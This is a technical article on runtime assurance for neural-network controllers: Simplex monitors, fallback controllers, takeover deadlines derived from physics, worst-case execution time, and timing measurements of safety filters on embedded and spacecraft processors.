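# Bounding the worst-case response time of safety monitors and fallback controllers around neural controllers

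## The monitor, the fallback controller and the time they take

Runtime assurance uses three programs to let an unverified controller drive a machine safely. The learned controller, a neural network with no safety guarantee of its own, normally drives the machine. The monitor, which has no learned components, checks many times a second whether the learned controller may stay in control. The fallback controller, a simple control law that engineers have verified, takes over when the monitor or a timer triggers the switch. Many authors call the learned controller the primary or high-performance controller, and the fallback controller the backup or high-assurance controller.

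A monitor and fallback controller are attractive because the safety argument can ignore how the network works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that verification gets no harder as the driving controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. Engineers do have to show that the fallback controller can keep the machine safe from a known set of states, called the recoverable set, and that it takes over before the machine leaves that set. They must therefore account for computing time as well as control.

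The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues proposed in 1994 for trying out new controllers on safety-critical machines. "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (Sha, 2001) presented the idea as a general principle. Crenshaw's dissertation (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second.

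*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the Simplex idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer can verify bubble sort, which is slow, but not a faster, more complicated program. The system runs the fast program first, but that program may only reorder the list and must finish before a timer expires. A quick check then tests whether the list is in order. If the timer runs out or the check fails, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct. The Boeing 777 similarly pairs elaborate normal flight software with a secondary controller derived from the control laws of the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft where the secondary controller can keep it stable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still uses the idea, putting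 a Simplex layer under machines that rely on large general-purpose networks.

### A pendulum on a shared chip

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built the arrangement around a Furuta pendulum, a standard laboratory test in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pole upright at the arm's end. The learned controller is a network of 769 parameters that the team trained in simulation. It reads the state $x$ (two angles and two angular velocities) and returns a motor command. The fallback controller is a linear law that multiplies the error in the state by four fixed numbers.

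The monitor computes one number, $x^T P x$, where $P$ is a fixed 4-by-4 matrix. The team chose $P$ so that every state with a value below 1 should lie in the recoverable set. When the value reaches 1, the fallback controller takes over and keeps control until the value drops below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. The monitor also checks whether the network's latest output is fresh, and the fallback controller takes over if it is late. To test the boundary, the team sampled it repeatedly while varying the model's parameters by 5% and found no state wrongly marked as recoverable. This supports the choice of $P$ but, as the team acknowledges, cannot guarantee that it is correct.

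All of this runs on a single chip. Software called a hypervisor divides the chip into separate virtual machines. The network runs under Linux on three virtual processors, and the monitor and the fallback controller share one virtual processor under a small real-time operating system.

### Switching or filtering

The pendulum's monitor has two options, the network's command or the fallback controller's. A safety filter changes the command instead. In the form that Hobbs and colleagues call active set invariance filtering, the filter takes the command $u_{\text{des}}$ that the learned controller proposes and finds the closest safe one:

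$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_i(x)\,u + b_i(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $U$ is the set of commands the actuators can carry out, and the inequalities together keep the state inside a safe region. Near a wall, a switching system would brake a car hard, while a filter would slow it gradually and let the learned controller choose among the commands that still satisfy the inequalities.

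Hobbs and colleagues attribute chattering commands to switching and say that filters avoid them. But Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, say that filters chatter too, because the constraints toggle on and off near the edge of the safe set.

The workload matters more for timing. The pendulum's monitor evaluates one fixed expression, whereas a filter solves an optimisation problem in every control period. When the command enters the equations of motion linearly, the problem is a convex quadratic program. Jäger and colleagues warn that it can otherwise become non-convex, which makes it hard to establish a firm limit on the solving time. If the solver fails or runs late, the safety guarantee may no longer hold.

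### Why a late decision is a wrong decision

In the sorting example, bubble sort can be slow and still give the right answer, because the list does not change while it runs. But a pole keeps falling while the fallback controller computes its response, so a response that would have been right earlier may be wrong by the time it arrives.

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the point with a simple moving object whose controller sets its acceleration directly. A vehicle that can brake at 1 m/s² and approaches a wall at 2 m/s needs $v^2/2a = 2$ metres to stop. If it brakes fully at exactly 2 metres from the wall, it just avoids a crash. If the same command arrives a tenth of a second later, the vehicle has 1.8 metres left and hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s. Nothing visibly goes wrong during that delay, but the vehicle enters what Hobbs and colleagues call inevitable collision states, from which no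 command can prevent the crash.

In May 2016, the student pilot of an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, losing an average of more than 90 feet every tenth of a second. An automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The arrangement is the same as for a neural controller, except that the unverified controller was a human.

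Starting a slow takeover earlier gives it more time to finish, but it also takes control from the driving controller in situations that controller could have handled. The F-16 system's designers counted an intervention as justified only if less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last possible moment, a threshold based on tests of when pilots would pull up. One pilot thought that a single false intervention would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

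If a monitor looks only at the present state, one bad command can also carry the machine out of the recoverable set before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead. They left out this prediction because time and computing resources were limited and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious. They never saw the failure in their experiments.

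Some components can be slow without making the robot unsafe. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), the learned part of a robot typically takes 590 milliseconds to make a decision, while the safety check takes 14 milliseconds. Only the check is on the safety-critical path, so the robot can crash if the check is late, whereas a delay in the learned part makes it perform worse.

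### From hazard to actuation

A control program usually runs as a set of tasks, each of which repeats at a fixed interval called its *period*. Each run must finish by its *deadline*. On the pendulum, the monitor has a period of 2 milliseconds, and the control task, which reads the sensors and drives the motor, has a period of 4 milliseconds. For both tasks, the deadline for each run is the start of the next.

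The *execution time* of a program is the processor time it needs when nothing interrupts it. It varies from run to run. The longest execution time over all inputs and all starting states of the hardware is the *worst-case execution time*, or WCET. Nobody can compute it exactly for every program: as TUHH's *WCET Basics*, from the Hamburg University of Technology, explains, a method that could do so would also settle whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible in general. Engineers look instead for a *WCET bound*, a number they can prove to be at least as large. Tests approach the same quantity from below, since the longest time anyone has seen, the *observed maximum*, may fall short of the true worst case:

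$$\text{observed maximum} \;\le\; \text{WCET} \;\le\; \text{WCET bound}$$

The literature uses the last two terms loosely. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, the standard survey by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, notes that people commonly use "WCET" for the upper bound. Authors also apply "worst-case" to measurements. Jäger and colleagues report that their robot's decision module takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case. The worst-case figure is an observed maximum, almost 150 times the average.

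All these quantities describe a program in isolation. The *response time* runs from the moment a task is ready until it finishes, including any time it spends waiting for other tasks. In a lecture, Puaut (2017) writes it as the task's WCET plus *interference*, which there means the time the processor spends on more urgent tasks. The word also covers the subtler delays that arise when programs on different processors compete for the same cache, memory or bus.

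The physical outcome depends on the total *reaction time*, from when a hazard arises to when the fallback controller's command acts on the machine. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots that learn from experience, recommends reporting a similar quantity, the age of the observation behind each action, because it includes perception, communication and queuing delays, which the model's own latency leaves out. Reaction time also includes the wait for the next sensor reading, since a hazard may arise just after the last one.

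The pendulum's published periods allow a rough estimate of the response time. This assumes that the monitor uses the control task's latest state measurement and that each task runs promptly when scheduled.

| Stage | What happens | Longest wait on the pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard to measurement | The hazard arises just after a sensor reading and stays invisible until the next | 4 ms |
| Measurement to verdict | The monitor's next run begins, and its response time follows | 2 ms, plus microseconds of computing |
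| Verdict to command | The control task's next run begins and sends the fallback controller's command | 4 ms, plus microseconds of computing |
| Command to force | The motor's torque builds up | depends on the motor |

That makes about 10 milliseconds before the motor begins to respond. If each task finished only at its deadline, the total would double to 20 milliseconds. The monitor's own computation adds only about 3.5 microseconds, the sum of the longest times Nesti and colleagues measured for computing $x^T P x$ and for choosing the controller. On this machine, the task periods account for most of the reaction time. If the monitor needs more computation or the processor is busier, execution and waiting can take up a much larger share.

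### Why the same code takes different times

Across 10,000 samples, the step that chooses between the pendulum's controllers took between 0.113 and 3.124 microseconds, a factor of about 28. Some of this spread can come from the program following different branches in different situations. But computing $x^T P x$ takes the same few multiplications and additions every time, and its measured time still ranged from 0.174 to 0.382 microseconds. Variation of this kind comes from the hardware or from brief interruptions.

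A processor works much faster than its main memory can deliver data, so it keeps copies of recently used data and instructions in a *cache*, a small, fast memory close by. If the item it needs is in the cache (a hit), the processor continues after a few clock cycles, but if the item is missing (a miss), it may wait a hundred cycles or more for main memory. Whether the entries of $P$ are in the cache depends on what has run since the monitor last used them. Another task may have replaced them with its own data, in which case the monitor has to fetch them again.

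The *pipeline* lets a processor work on several instructions at once. While it executes one, it decodes the next and fetches the one after that. The pipeline stalls when an instruction must wait for another's result. At a branch, where the program may continue in either of two ways, many processors predict the direction and start on it early. If the prediction is wrong, they discard that work. The time an instruction takes therefore depends on the instructions around it and on the processor's earlier predictions.

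Features such as caches and branch prediction make programs fast on average. A safety monitor usually repeats the same routine, with its data in the cache and its branches going the usual way. When the pole is falling and the program takes the path to the fallback controller, it may be using that code for the first time in hours. Timings from ordinary operation are therefore poor evidence of how long the slowest run takes.

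The learned controller's response time varies far more. On the pendulum, the round trip from the monitor's side to the network and back took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds. The maximum is 24 microseconds short of the 4-millisecond control period. If a round trip took longer than the period, the freshness check is meant to catch it, and safety would then depend on how quickly the monitor and the fallback controller respond.

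### The claims that make up a guarantee

Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: protection (faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part), timeliness (the simple part meets its timing constraints), and fault tolerance (the simple part works correctly despite the faults the designers assumed). Timeliness needs the most explanation. A full argument for it has six steps, most of which need a result from the step before.

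1. *A deadline from the physics.* Engineers work out how long the machine can continue under the worst command the learned controller might give and still be in the recoverable set when the fallback controller acts.
2. *Bounded work.* They choose a monitor and a fallback controller whose loops all have a known maximum number of rounds. A solver that repeats until its answer is good enough does not qualify unless someone also limits the repetitions.
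3. *A WCET bound.* They prove how long that work can take on the actual processor, whatever its cache and pipeline contain at the start.
4. *A response time.* They add the waiting for other tasks, and then the sensor, communication and actuator delays, and compare the total with the deadline from the first step.
5. *Isolation.* They show that the learned controller cannot invalidate these numbers by crashing, by holding on to the processor or by flooding the shared memory. The pendulum's hypervisor can divide the cache between the two sides and reserve memory bandwidth for each.
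6. *Evidence.* They measure the finished machine. One run above the bound refutes it, while 10,000 runs below it, as on the pendulum, show only that those runs were fast enough.

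## Working out how fast the takeover must be

The deadline for a takeover depends on how the machine moves, what state it is in and how strong its actuators are. Engineers calculate the deadline for the worst commands the learned controller could send, so it does not depend on how the network was trained, and they can calculate it before they choose a processor or write the monitor.

### The general condition

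Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, studies learned controllers that balance load between the cells of a mobile network, and distinguishes three sets of states. The *safe set* contains every state the operator can tolerate, here those with no overloaded cell. The *recoverable set* lies within it and can be smaller, because a network with no overloaded cell may still be heading for an overload that the fallback controller is too weak to prevent. The *trigger set* lies within the recoverable set, and the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge only while the state is in the trigger set. According to Al-Eryani, a common error is to treat the safe and recoverable sets as the same, with the result that the monitor may step in too late.

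The trigger set has to be smaller than the recoverable set by enough to absorb the delay. Let $R$ be the recoverable set and $\delta$ the longest possible reaction time. Write $\text{Reach}_\delta(x)$ for all the states the machine can get to from $x$ within time $\delta$, whatever commands the learned controller sends. The learned controller may then drive only in

$$T_\delta = \{x : \text{Reach}_\delta(x) \subseteq R\}$$

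A longer delay gives the machine time to reach more states, so fewer starting states pass the test and $T_\delta$ shrinks. If the delay is long enough, no state passes, and the fallback controller has to drive all the time.

How quickly the set shrinks depends on the machine. In one of Al-Eryani's simulated networks, the fastest-growing load imbalance increases by 8% per control step if uncorrected, and in another by 48%. A two-step delay lets the imbalance grow by 17% in the first network and more than double in the second.

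### A braking car

A car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 20 metres away, and its fallback controller brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs $15^2/(2 \times 6) = 18.75$ metres to stop, which leaves 1.25 metres. At a constant 15 m/s, it covers that distance in $1.25/15$ seconds, or about 83 milliseconds.

But the learned controller might accelerate during the delay. The car would then cover more ground before braking and would also have to brake from a higher speed. With acceleration $a$ and braking $b$, the distance it needs is

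$$d(\delta) = v\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a\delta^2 + \frac{(v + a\delta)^2}{2b}$$

For $a = 3$ m/s², setting this equal to 20 metres gives $2.25\,\delta^2 + 22.5\,\delta + 18.75 = 20$, so the deadline is $\delta \approx 0.055$ seconds, or 55 milliseconds. The car gains less than 0.2 m/s in that time, yet the deadline is a third shorter than at constant speed. Nearly all the loss comes from the longer stopping distance, because each millisecond of delay adds 15 millimetres of travel before braking and 7.5 millimetres to the braking distance. If engineers designed for the constant-speed deadline of 83 milliseconds and the learned controller accelerated, the car would hit the obstacle at about 2.8 m/s.

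*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) uses a version of this formula for a car following another. That version comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated driving that also assumes the following car accelerates as hard as it can until it reacts.

The same formula shows how delay eats into the region where the learned controller may drive:

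| Total reaction time | Distance needed at 15 m/s | Highest permitted speed 20 m from the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 18.8 m | 15.5 m/s |
| 100 ms | 21.0 m | 14.6 m/s |
| 200 ms | 23.3 m | 13.8 m/s |
| 500 ms | 30.6 m | 11.4 m/s |
| 1 s | 43.5 m | 8.1 m/s |

Engineers can regain some of this by limiting what the learned controller can do. If a simple, verified limiter blocks acceleration whenever an obstacle is near, the worst case becomes constant speed and the deadline returns to 83 milliseconds. The lost region matters most for machines that must run near their limits. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) describes a full-scale autonomous racecar whose driving controller runs unmodified while the system works out ahead of time when to switch to a trusted recovery mode. The system scheduled every recovery in real time, in the rain and at the limits of the car's handling. Its guarantee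 depends on the proof that the recovery mode works.

The deadline also depends heavily on the assumed deceleration. If a damp road reduces it from 6 to 5.6 m/s², the car needs just over 20 metres to stop, and even an instant takeover comes too late. A deadline is therefore of little use unless the engineers also state the worst road, the heaviest load and the most worn brakes for which it holds.

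### What remains for computing

The monitor and the fallback controller cannot use all 55 milliseconds. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every 20 milliseconds, each reading is 10 milliseconds old when the monitor receives it, and the brakes take 5 milliseconds to respond. That leaves

$$55 - 20 - 10 - 5 = 20 \text{ milliseconds}$$

for the monitor and the fallback controller together, including any time they spend waiting for the processor. How the two tasks share it is a matter of scheduling.

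As with the pendulum, the worst-case response time must include the whole sampling period, here 20 milliseconds, because a guarantee has to cover the longest wait for a reading rather than the 10-millisecond average. If the sensor measures the car one centimetre before the point where the monitor should act, the monitor correctly leaves the learned controller in charge. The car crosses that point less than a millisecond later, but the sensor takes no new reading for almost 20 milliseconds, during which the car travels about 30 centimetres.

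Nigam and Talcott require engineers to prove two properties. The sampling interval must be short enough that the monitor does not miss a dangerous state, and the fallback controller must restore a low level of risk within a fixed time. They generate these proofs automatically by turning the car's motion into constraints for a solver. A shorter interval makes the proof easier but requires the monitor to run more often. In the braking example, sampling every 10 milliseconds would raise the computing budget from 20 to 30 milliseconds, but the monitor would have to run twice as often.

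Old data makes the car look farther from the obstacle than it is, by 15 centimetres if the reading is 10 milliseconds old and the car is travelling at 15 m/s. Engineers can subtract this age from the budget, as above, or have the monitor project the reading forward to the present, assuming the worst command. Al-Eryani tested what happens without either correction in an experiment where an attacker falsified some of the measurements. The monitor inferred the state from a window of several readings, so its estimate described the start of the window. The load deviation peaked at 58% of the safe limit when the monitor projected this estimate forward, and at more than 18 times the limit when it used the estimate directly.

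In the braking example, a single missing reading would make the monitor wait another 20 milliseconds, which uses the entire computing budget. The monitor must therefore either take over when a reading does not arrive on time or start taking over earlier. Nigam and Talcott define risk levels that start the takeover earlier, adding one sampling period of reaction time for each wrong reading the system should tolerate. For this car, each added period increases the distance at which the monitor must act by 45 centimetres.

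Errors in the measured distance also shorten the deadline. If the sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the deadline falls from 55 to 33 milliseconds, which is less than the 35 milliseconds that sampling, the age of the sensor data and the brakes already take up. Errors in the model of the machine have a similar effect. In a robot study from Freiberg and Lisbon, the monitor had to predict further ahead because of them.

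### Safety margins measured in time

Most monitors compare a distance or some other physical margin with a threshold. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) converts the margin into seconds instead. The conversion happens before the machine runs, so the monitor only has to evaluate a short formula. In Malik's motivating case, a yes-or-no check would find no problem with a car whose current command will remain safe for only 19 milliseconds, even though the car needs 20 to compute and verify a new one.

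Let $L$ be the longest time the car needs to compute, verify and hand over to a new command, and let $\Delta t$ be the sampling period. Malik's system starts computing once the remaining safe time falls to $L + 2\Delta t$. With $L = 50$ and $\Delta t = 20$ milliseconds, the threshold is 90 milliseconds. If the previous reading was just above the threshold, at least 70 milliseconds remain at the current reading, and at least 20 will remain when the new command is due. That is long enough to reach the next reading, when the fallback controller can take over if the new command has failed.

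In Malik's simulations, two systems that compared the gap between cars to a fixed threshold acted too late in every setting. Malik's system stayed safe, as did one that re-simulated the car's motion at every reading. Re-simulating took a median of 121 microseconds per check on a small processor, while Malik's formula took 2.

Two of Malik's assumptions need care when the driving controller is a neural network. The safety proof treats the switch to the fallback controller as instantaneous, so engineers have to add the real switching delay to the threshold that triggers the switch. The formula also uses only the gap, and assumes that the controller closes the gap more slowly as it shrinks. An unverified network may not slow down this way, so a monitor around one would also have to account for the closing speed.

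Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint*, start from the length of the disturbance. They ask how much margin a machine needs if an attacker controls its commands for a known time $\eta$. A learned controller at its worst is no different from such an attacker. Let $h(x)$ be the safety margin, which reaches zero at the edge of the safe set, and let $c$ be the margin when the bad commands begin. In the simplest case, the machine survives them if

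$$\dot{h}(x, u) \ge -\frac{c}{\eta} \quad \text{for every safe state } x \text{ and every possible command } u$$

Even the worst command must not reduce the margin by more than $c$ metres in $\eta$ seconds. For the braking car, $h$ can be the gap minus the stopping distance, so $c$ is 1.25 metres. The margin shrinks at $v(1 + a/b)$, which rises to 22.75 m/s as the car accelerates. Dividing 1.25 by 22.75 gives 54.9 milliseconds, just under the exact answer.

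The framework also requires the machine to rebuild its margin before the next disturbance. Al Maruf and colleagues tested it on a simulated cruise control that updates its command every 0.1 seconds and must stay at least 2 units behind the car in front. To keep that distance through four consecutive bad commands, the cruise control had to start at least 2.8 units back with the gap already widening. It then needed at least four periods of correct control before another attack.

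Their framework covers many ways of recovering from an attack, such as restarting the controller at fixed intervals. For the Simplex architecture, however, they assume the switch is instant and do not calculate a delay. Engineers can still apply the general result by treating the whole reaction time as a period of bad commands that ends when the fallback controller acts.

### The fault-tolerant time interval in cars

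ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has its own version of this budget, called the *fault-tolerant time interval*. This is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Engineers divide the response into detection, which lasts from the fault until the system detects it, and reaction, which lasts from then until the vehicle reaches a safe state or enters a temporary emergency mode. Together, these must take less time than the interval. In the braking example, detection includes the wait for a reading, the reading's age and the monitor's response time, while reaction includes the time taken by the fallback controller and the brakes.

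The definition is easy to misapply to a moving vehicle. The figures agree with the physics if the interval ends when the car leaves the recoverable set and the reaction ends when the brakes are fully on. If the example car keeps accelerating, it hits the obstacle after 1.19 seconds. An engineer who treated the collision as the hazardous event might conclude that a takeover after half a second is early enough, although by then the car can no longer stop before the obstacle. If the engineer counted a standstill as the safe state, the reaction would include about 2.5 seconds of braking, and the design would fail the timing check even though the car stops in time.

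ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers failures that occur even when the system runs as built, such as a network mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow. The takeover deadline is the same in both cases because it is calculated for the worst possible command, whatever the cause.

### Hard limits and statistical ones

The deadlines of Nigam and Talcott, Malik, and Al Maruf and colleagues are hard, meaning that the takeover always comes in time if the model of the machine is right and every delay stays within its stated limit. Al-Eryani's result is hard only under some kinds of measurement noise. If the noise has a known maximum, the monitor can check every state that fits the readings and take over if any of them lies outside the trigger set. This is always safe, but the more noise there is, the more often the monitor interrupts the learned controller unnecessarily.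 Under the usual bell-curve model, noise has no maximum, so an extreme error can always cause a wrong decision, and the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

Al-Eryani leaves the largest tolerable delay to a companion manuscript with Baroudi, which is still in preparation. Other radio-network studies from 2026 set a total time limit that several steps share. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) requires that deciding, checking the decision and enforcing it together take no longer than the control period. If a network acts once a second, its monitor therefore has less than a second.

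*Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) measured the enforcement step on a test network. Over 750 runs, the step took a median of 265 milliseconds and at most 339. Most of the total delay came from the AI agents, which act only once every 5 seconds, and from observing the network, which takes about another second. The researchers estimated the total at 7 seconds and made the system wait 8 seconds between changes. The estimated total is useful for design, but it relies partly on an observed maximum, so it is neither a hard limit nor a statistical bound with a stated probability.

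In *xTRUCE* (2026), a program had 0.1 seconds to check the proposals of several AI applications. It met that limit in 89.3% of 540 control periods on a live test network. In the other 58, the system discarded the late result and used settings it had already verified. Its safety therefore does not depend on how often the program is late, provided the timer works and a verified setting is always ready.

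Engineers can also derive a deadline from recorded runs by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that needs no model of the machine. For example, they could record how long the machine stayed recoverable in each of 999 emergencies and set the deadline at the tenth-shortest time. If the next emergency comes from the same mix of situations, the chance that it allows less time than the deadline is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Choosing the shortest time instead lowers this bound only to 1 in 1,000, so bounding rarer failures requires far more data. The probability is an average over all emergencies, so the deadline could fail often on ice even if it almost always holds on dry roads. Retraining the learned controller may change the mix of emergencies, so the old recordings no longer support the deadline.

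## Choosing a monitor whose work is bounded

In the braking example, the monitor and the fallback controller share 20 milliseconds. Whether a monitor fits into its share depends first on the maximum number of steps its algorithm can take. A simple feed-forward network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, while an optimisation routine with no learned parts may run its main loop ten times for one input and ten thousand for the next. Keeping neural networks out of the monitor therefore does not limit the number of steps.

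The main kinds of monitor differ in what sets the number of steps and in what engineers give up to keep it small:

| Monitor | What sets the number of steps | What a firm limit costs |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or ellipsoid check | Number of state variables | Takeovers in recoverable states outside the ellipsoid |
| Lookup in precomputed regions | Number of stored regions | Memory, which grows quickly with the size of the problem |
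| Quadratic-program filter | Iterations of the solver | Extra iterations in easy cases, or long analysis beforehand |
| Filter that simulates the fallback controller | Length of the simulation divided by its time step | Coarse steps can miss a danger between two predicted states |
| Filter with a nonlinear solver | Usually no useful limit | A solver that stops early may have no safe command to offer |
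| Online reachability analysis | Time steps, obstacles and refinements | Coarse predictions cause needless takeovers |
| Black-box Simplex | Length of the plan it checks, unless a timer ends the check | Needless takeovers whenever a check runs late |

### Fixed formulas and stored tables

Computing the pendulum monitor's $x^T P x$ takes $n^2 + n$ multiplications for $n$ state variables. The pendulum has four state variables, so the computation takes 20 multiplications, whatever their values.

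The drawback is that the monitor takes control away in some recoverable states. The states that pass the test form an ellipsoid, which must fit inside the recoverable set, and every recoverable state outside the ellipsoid fails. If the recoverable set were a box, the largest ellipsoid inside it would fill 79% of the box with two state variables but only 31% with four. Finding such a region can also be hard. According to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, engineers can calculate a fallback controller and a switching rule together if the machine's equations and limits are linear, but no direct method exists for nonlinear machines.

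Engineers can cover more of the recoverable set by storing many regions for the monitor to search. If the monitor tests them one by one, its worst-case time is the number of regions times the time for one test. Such tests can be very quick, as the average of 0.028 milliseconds for Jäger and colleagues' robot suggests, but the number of regions can become unmanageably large.

The same problem arises in *model predictive control*, where a controller solves an optimisation problem to plan its commands several time steps ahead, carries out the first command and plans again. One version solves every possible optimisation problem in advance and stores the answers in a table. Arnström, Broman and Axehill (2023), in *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control*, note that this makes the worst case trivial to analyse, but that the table soon outgrows the memory of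 a small embedded computer. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally needed a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Its developers made it practical by thinning out the table and compressing the result into neural networks. The networks also do a fixed amount of work, but their answers can differ from the table's, so a monitor built this way is itself a learned component that someone has to verify.

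### Barrier functions and the filters built on them

A safety filter replaces the table with a rule about how fast the machine may approach danger. A *control barrier function* is a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and for which the machine always has some command $u$ that satisfies

$$\dot{h}(x, u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The margin $h$ may shrink quickly well inside the region, but it must not shrink at the edge.

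For the braking car, $h$ can again be the gap minus the stopping distance. If $\alpha(h)$ equals $h$ per second, the condition limits the acceleration to

$$u \le b\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right)$$

For a car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at up to 6 m/s², the filter limits acceleration to 6.5 m/s² when the obstacle is 50 metres away. This has no effect if the car can only accelerate at 3 m/s². At 30 metres the car has to brake at 1.5 m/s² or more, and at 20 metres at 5.5 m/s² or more. A smaller $\alpha$ would make the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

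This filter needs no solver, because it only has to take the smaller of the network's command and the limit. A machine with several motors and several safety rules is harder, since the closest permitted command may lie against any combination of limits. If the machine moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, each barrier function adds one constraint:

$$\nabla h_i(x)\,\bigl(f(x) + g(x)u\bigr) + \alpha_i(h_i(x)) \ge 0$$

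The state is known when the filter runs, so each constraint is linear in $u$. Finding the closest permitted command is then a *quadratic program*, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints.

An explicit filter of this type requires engineers to work out suitable functions $h_i$ beforehand. An implicit filter instead simulates the fallback controller from the current state and derives the constraints from the predicted path. Simulating 20 seconds takes 20 one-second steps or two ten-second steps. The longer steps save time, but the filter examines only two future states and could miss a collision between them.

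A discrete filter predicts the state at the next time step for each candidate command and limits how much $h$ may fall by then. This suits monitors that run infrequently, but the command usually enters the prediction nonlinearly. The filter then needs a general nonlinear solver, which may take a very long time or fail to find a safe command even when one exists.

### Timings on spacecraft processors

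In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) timed all three filters on a simulated task in which one spacecraft inspects another. The learned controller has two hidden layers of 256 nodes and commands thrust along three axes. Six barrier functions keep the spacecraft from colliding, straying too far or flying too fast.

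The team used three commercial Nvidia boards (the Jetson AGX Orin, Orin Nano and AGX Xavier) and the Unibap iX10, a radiation-tolerant computer for spacecraft. They ran 1,000 tests per configuration on the commercial boards and 10,000 on the iX10. Half of the configurations started only from states inside the safe region, while the other half could also start outside it. When the team timed a filter alone, they gave it random commands instead of the network's.

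The iX10 results below come, for each program, from whichever group of starting states contained the longest run. The nonlinear solver's tolerance was 0.001.

| Program on the iX10 | Median | Mean | Observed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controller (11 inputs) | 0.025 ms | 0.026 ms | 0.16 ms |
| Explicit filter | 0.11 ms | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Implicit filter, 2 steps of 10 s | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | 0.81 ms |
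| Implicit filter, 20 steps of 1 s | 5.3 ms | 5.4 ms | 9.2 ms |
| Discrete filter, predicting 1 s ahead | 3.9 ms | 39 ms | 17,362 ms |
| Discrete filter, predicting 10 s ahead | 8.4 ms | 317 ms | 60,000 ms |

The safety filter was the unpredictable part of this system. The network's slowest run took about six times its median, while the last filter's took more than 7,000 times its median and ended only because the team stopped the solver after 60 seconds. Because the mean over 10,000 runs was 317 milliseconds, at most 52 runs, or about one in 200, could have lasted that long. Someone who ran the filter a few dozen times could easily have seen nothing slower than a few tens of milliseconds. The longest runs also started from states inside the safe region, so engineers cannot assume that slow runs occur only in emergencies.

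The network's timing figures exclude its first run, when the software library compiles the network. That run took up to 0.79 milliseconds, five times the maximum for later runs. Engineers can avoid this delay in operation by running the network once before the spacecraft relies on it.

The discrete filter's running time also depended on which network supplied the commands. With the 11-input network and predictions one second ahead, the observed maximum was 12 milliseconds, including the network's own running time. With a 6-input network trained for the same task, it was almost 35 seconds. Dunlap and colleagues explain that safer commands let the solver finish sooner. A filter like this therefore runs fastest when it is least needed, and retraining the controller could change the filter's timing even if the filter's code stays the same.

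Dunlap and colleagues conclude from the observed maxima that everything except the discrete filter could run ten times a second on the commercial boards. But two of their measurements exceed the 100 milliseconds this allows per run. The explicit filter once took 148 milliseconds on the Orin Nano, where its median was 4.4 milliseconds. The implicit filter with ten-second steps took up to 543 milliseconds on the AGX Xavier, although that whole row of figures may be mislabelled, because it closely resembles the discrete filter's row for the same board.

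The quadratic program probably had little to do with the 148-millisecond run. That run accounts for nearly all the variation in its group of 1,000, for which the filter ran in Python on top of a robotics message system. On the iX10, where the team used C++ and simple test scripts, none of the 20,000 runs of the explicit filter alone took longer than 0.42 milliseconds. The hardware also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

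### Counting every path through a solver

The explicit filter's good results are still only observed maxima, because its solver repeats a loop until it finds the answer. Nearly all solvers let the user set a maximum number of iterations. Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025), in *EIQP*, call this a cheat, since a solver that reaches the maximum may return a poor solution. In a safety filter, a poor solution may be a command that breaks the constraints the filter exists to enforce. Engineers need a proof that the solver always finds the answer within a known number of iterations.

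The way to bound a solver's work depends on its type. *Active-set* solvers rely on the fact that, at the best solution, some constraints hold exactly and the rest do not matter. If these constraints were known in advance, the solver would only have to solve a set of linear equations. Instead, it starts with a trial list called the working set, solves the equations, uses the result to add or remove a constraint, and repeats. Twenty constraints allow more than a million lists, and the theoretical worst-case number of iterations grows exponentially with the number of constraints, although real problems usually need few.

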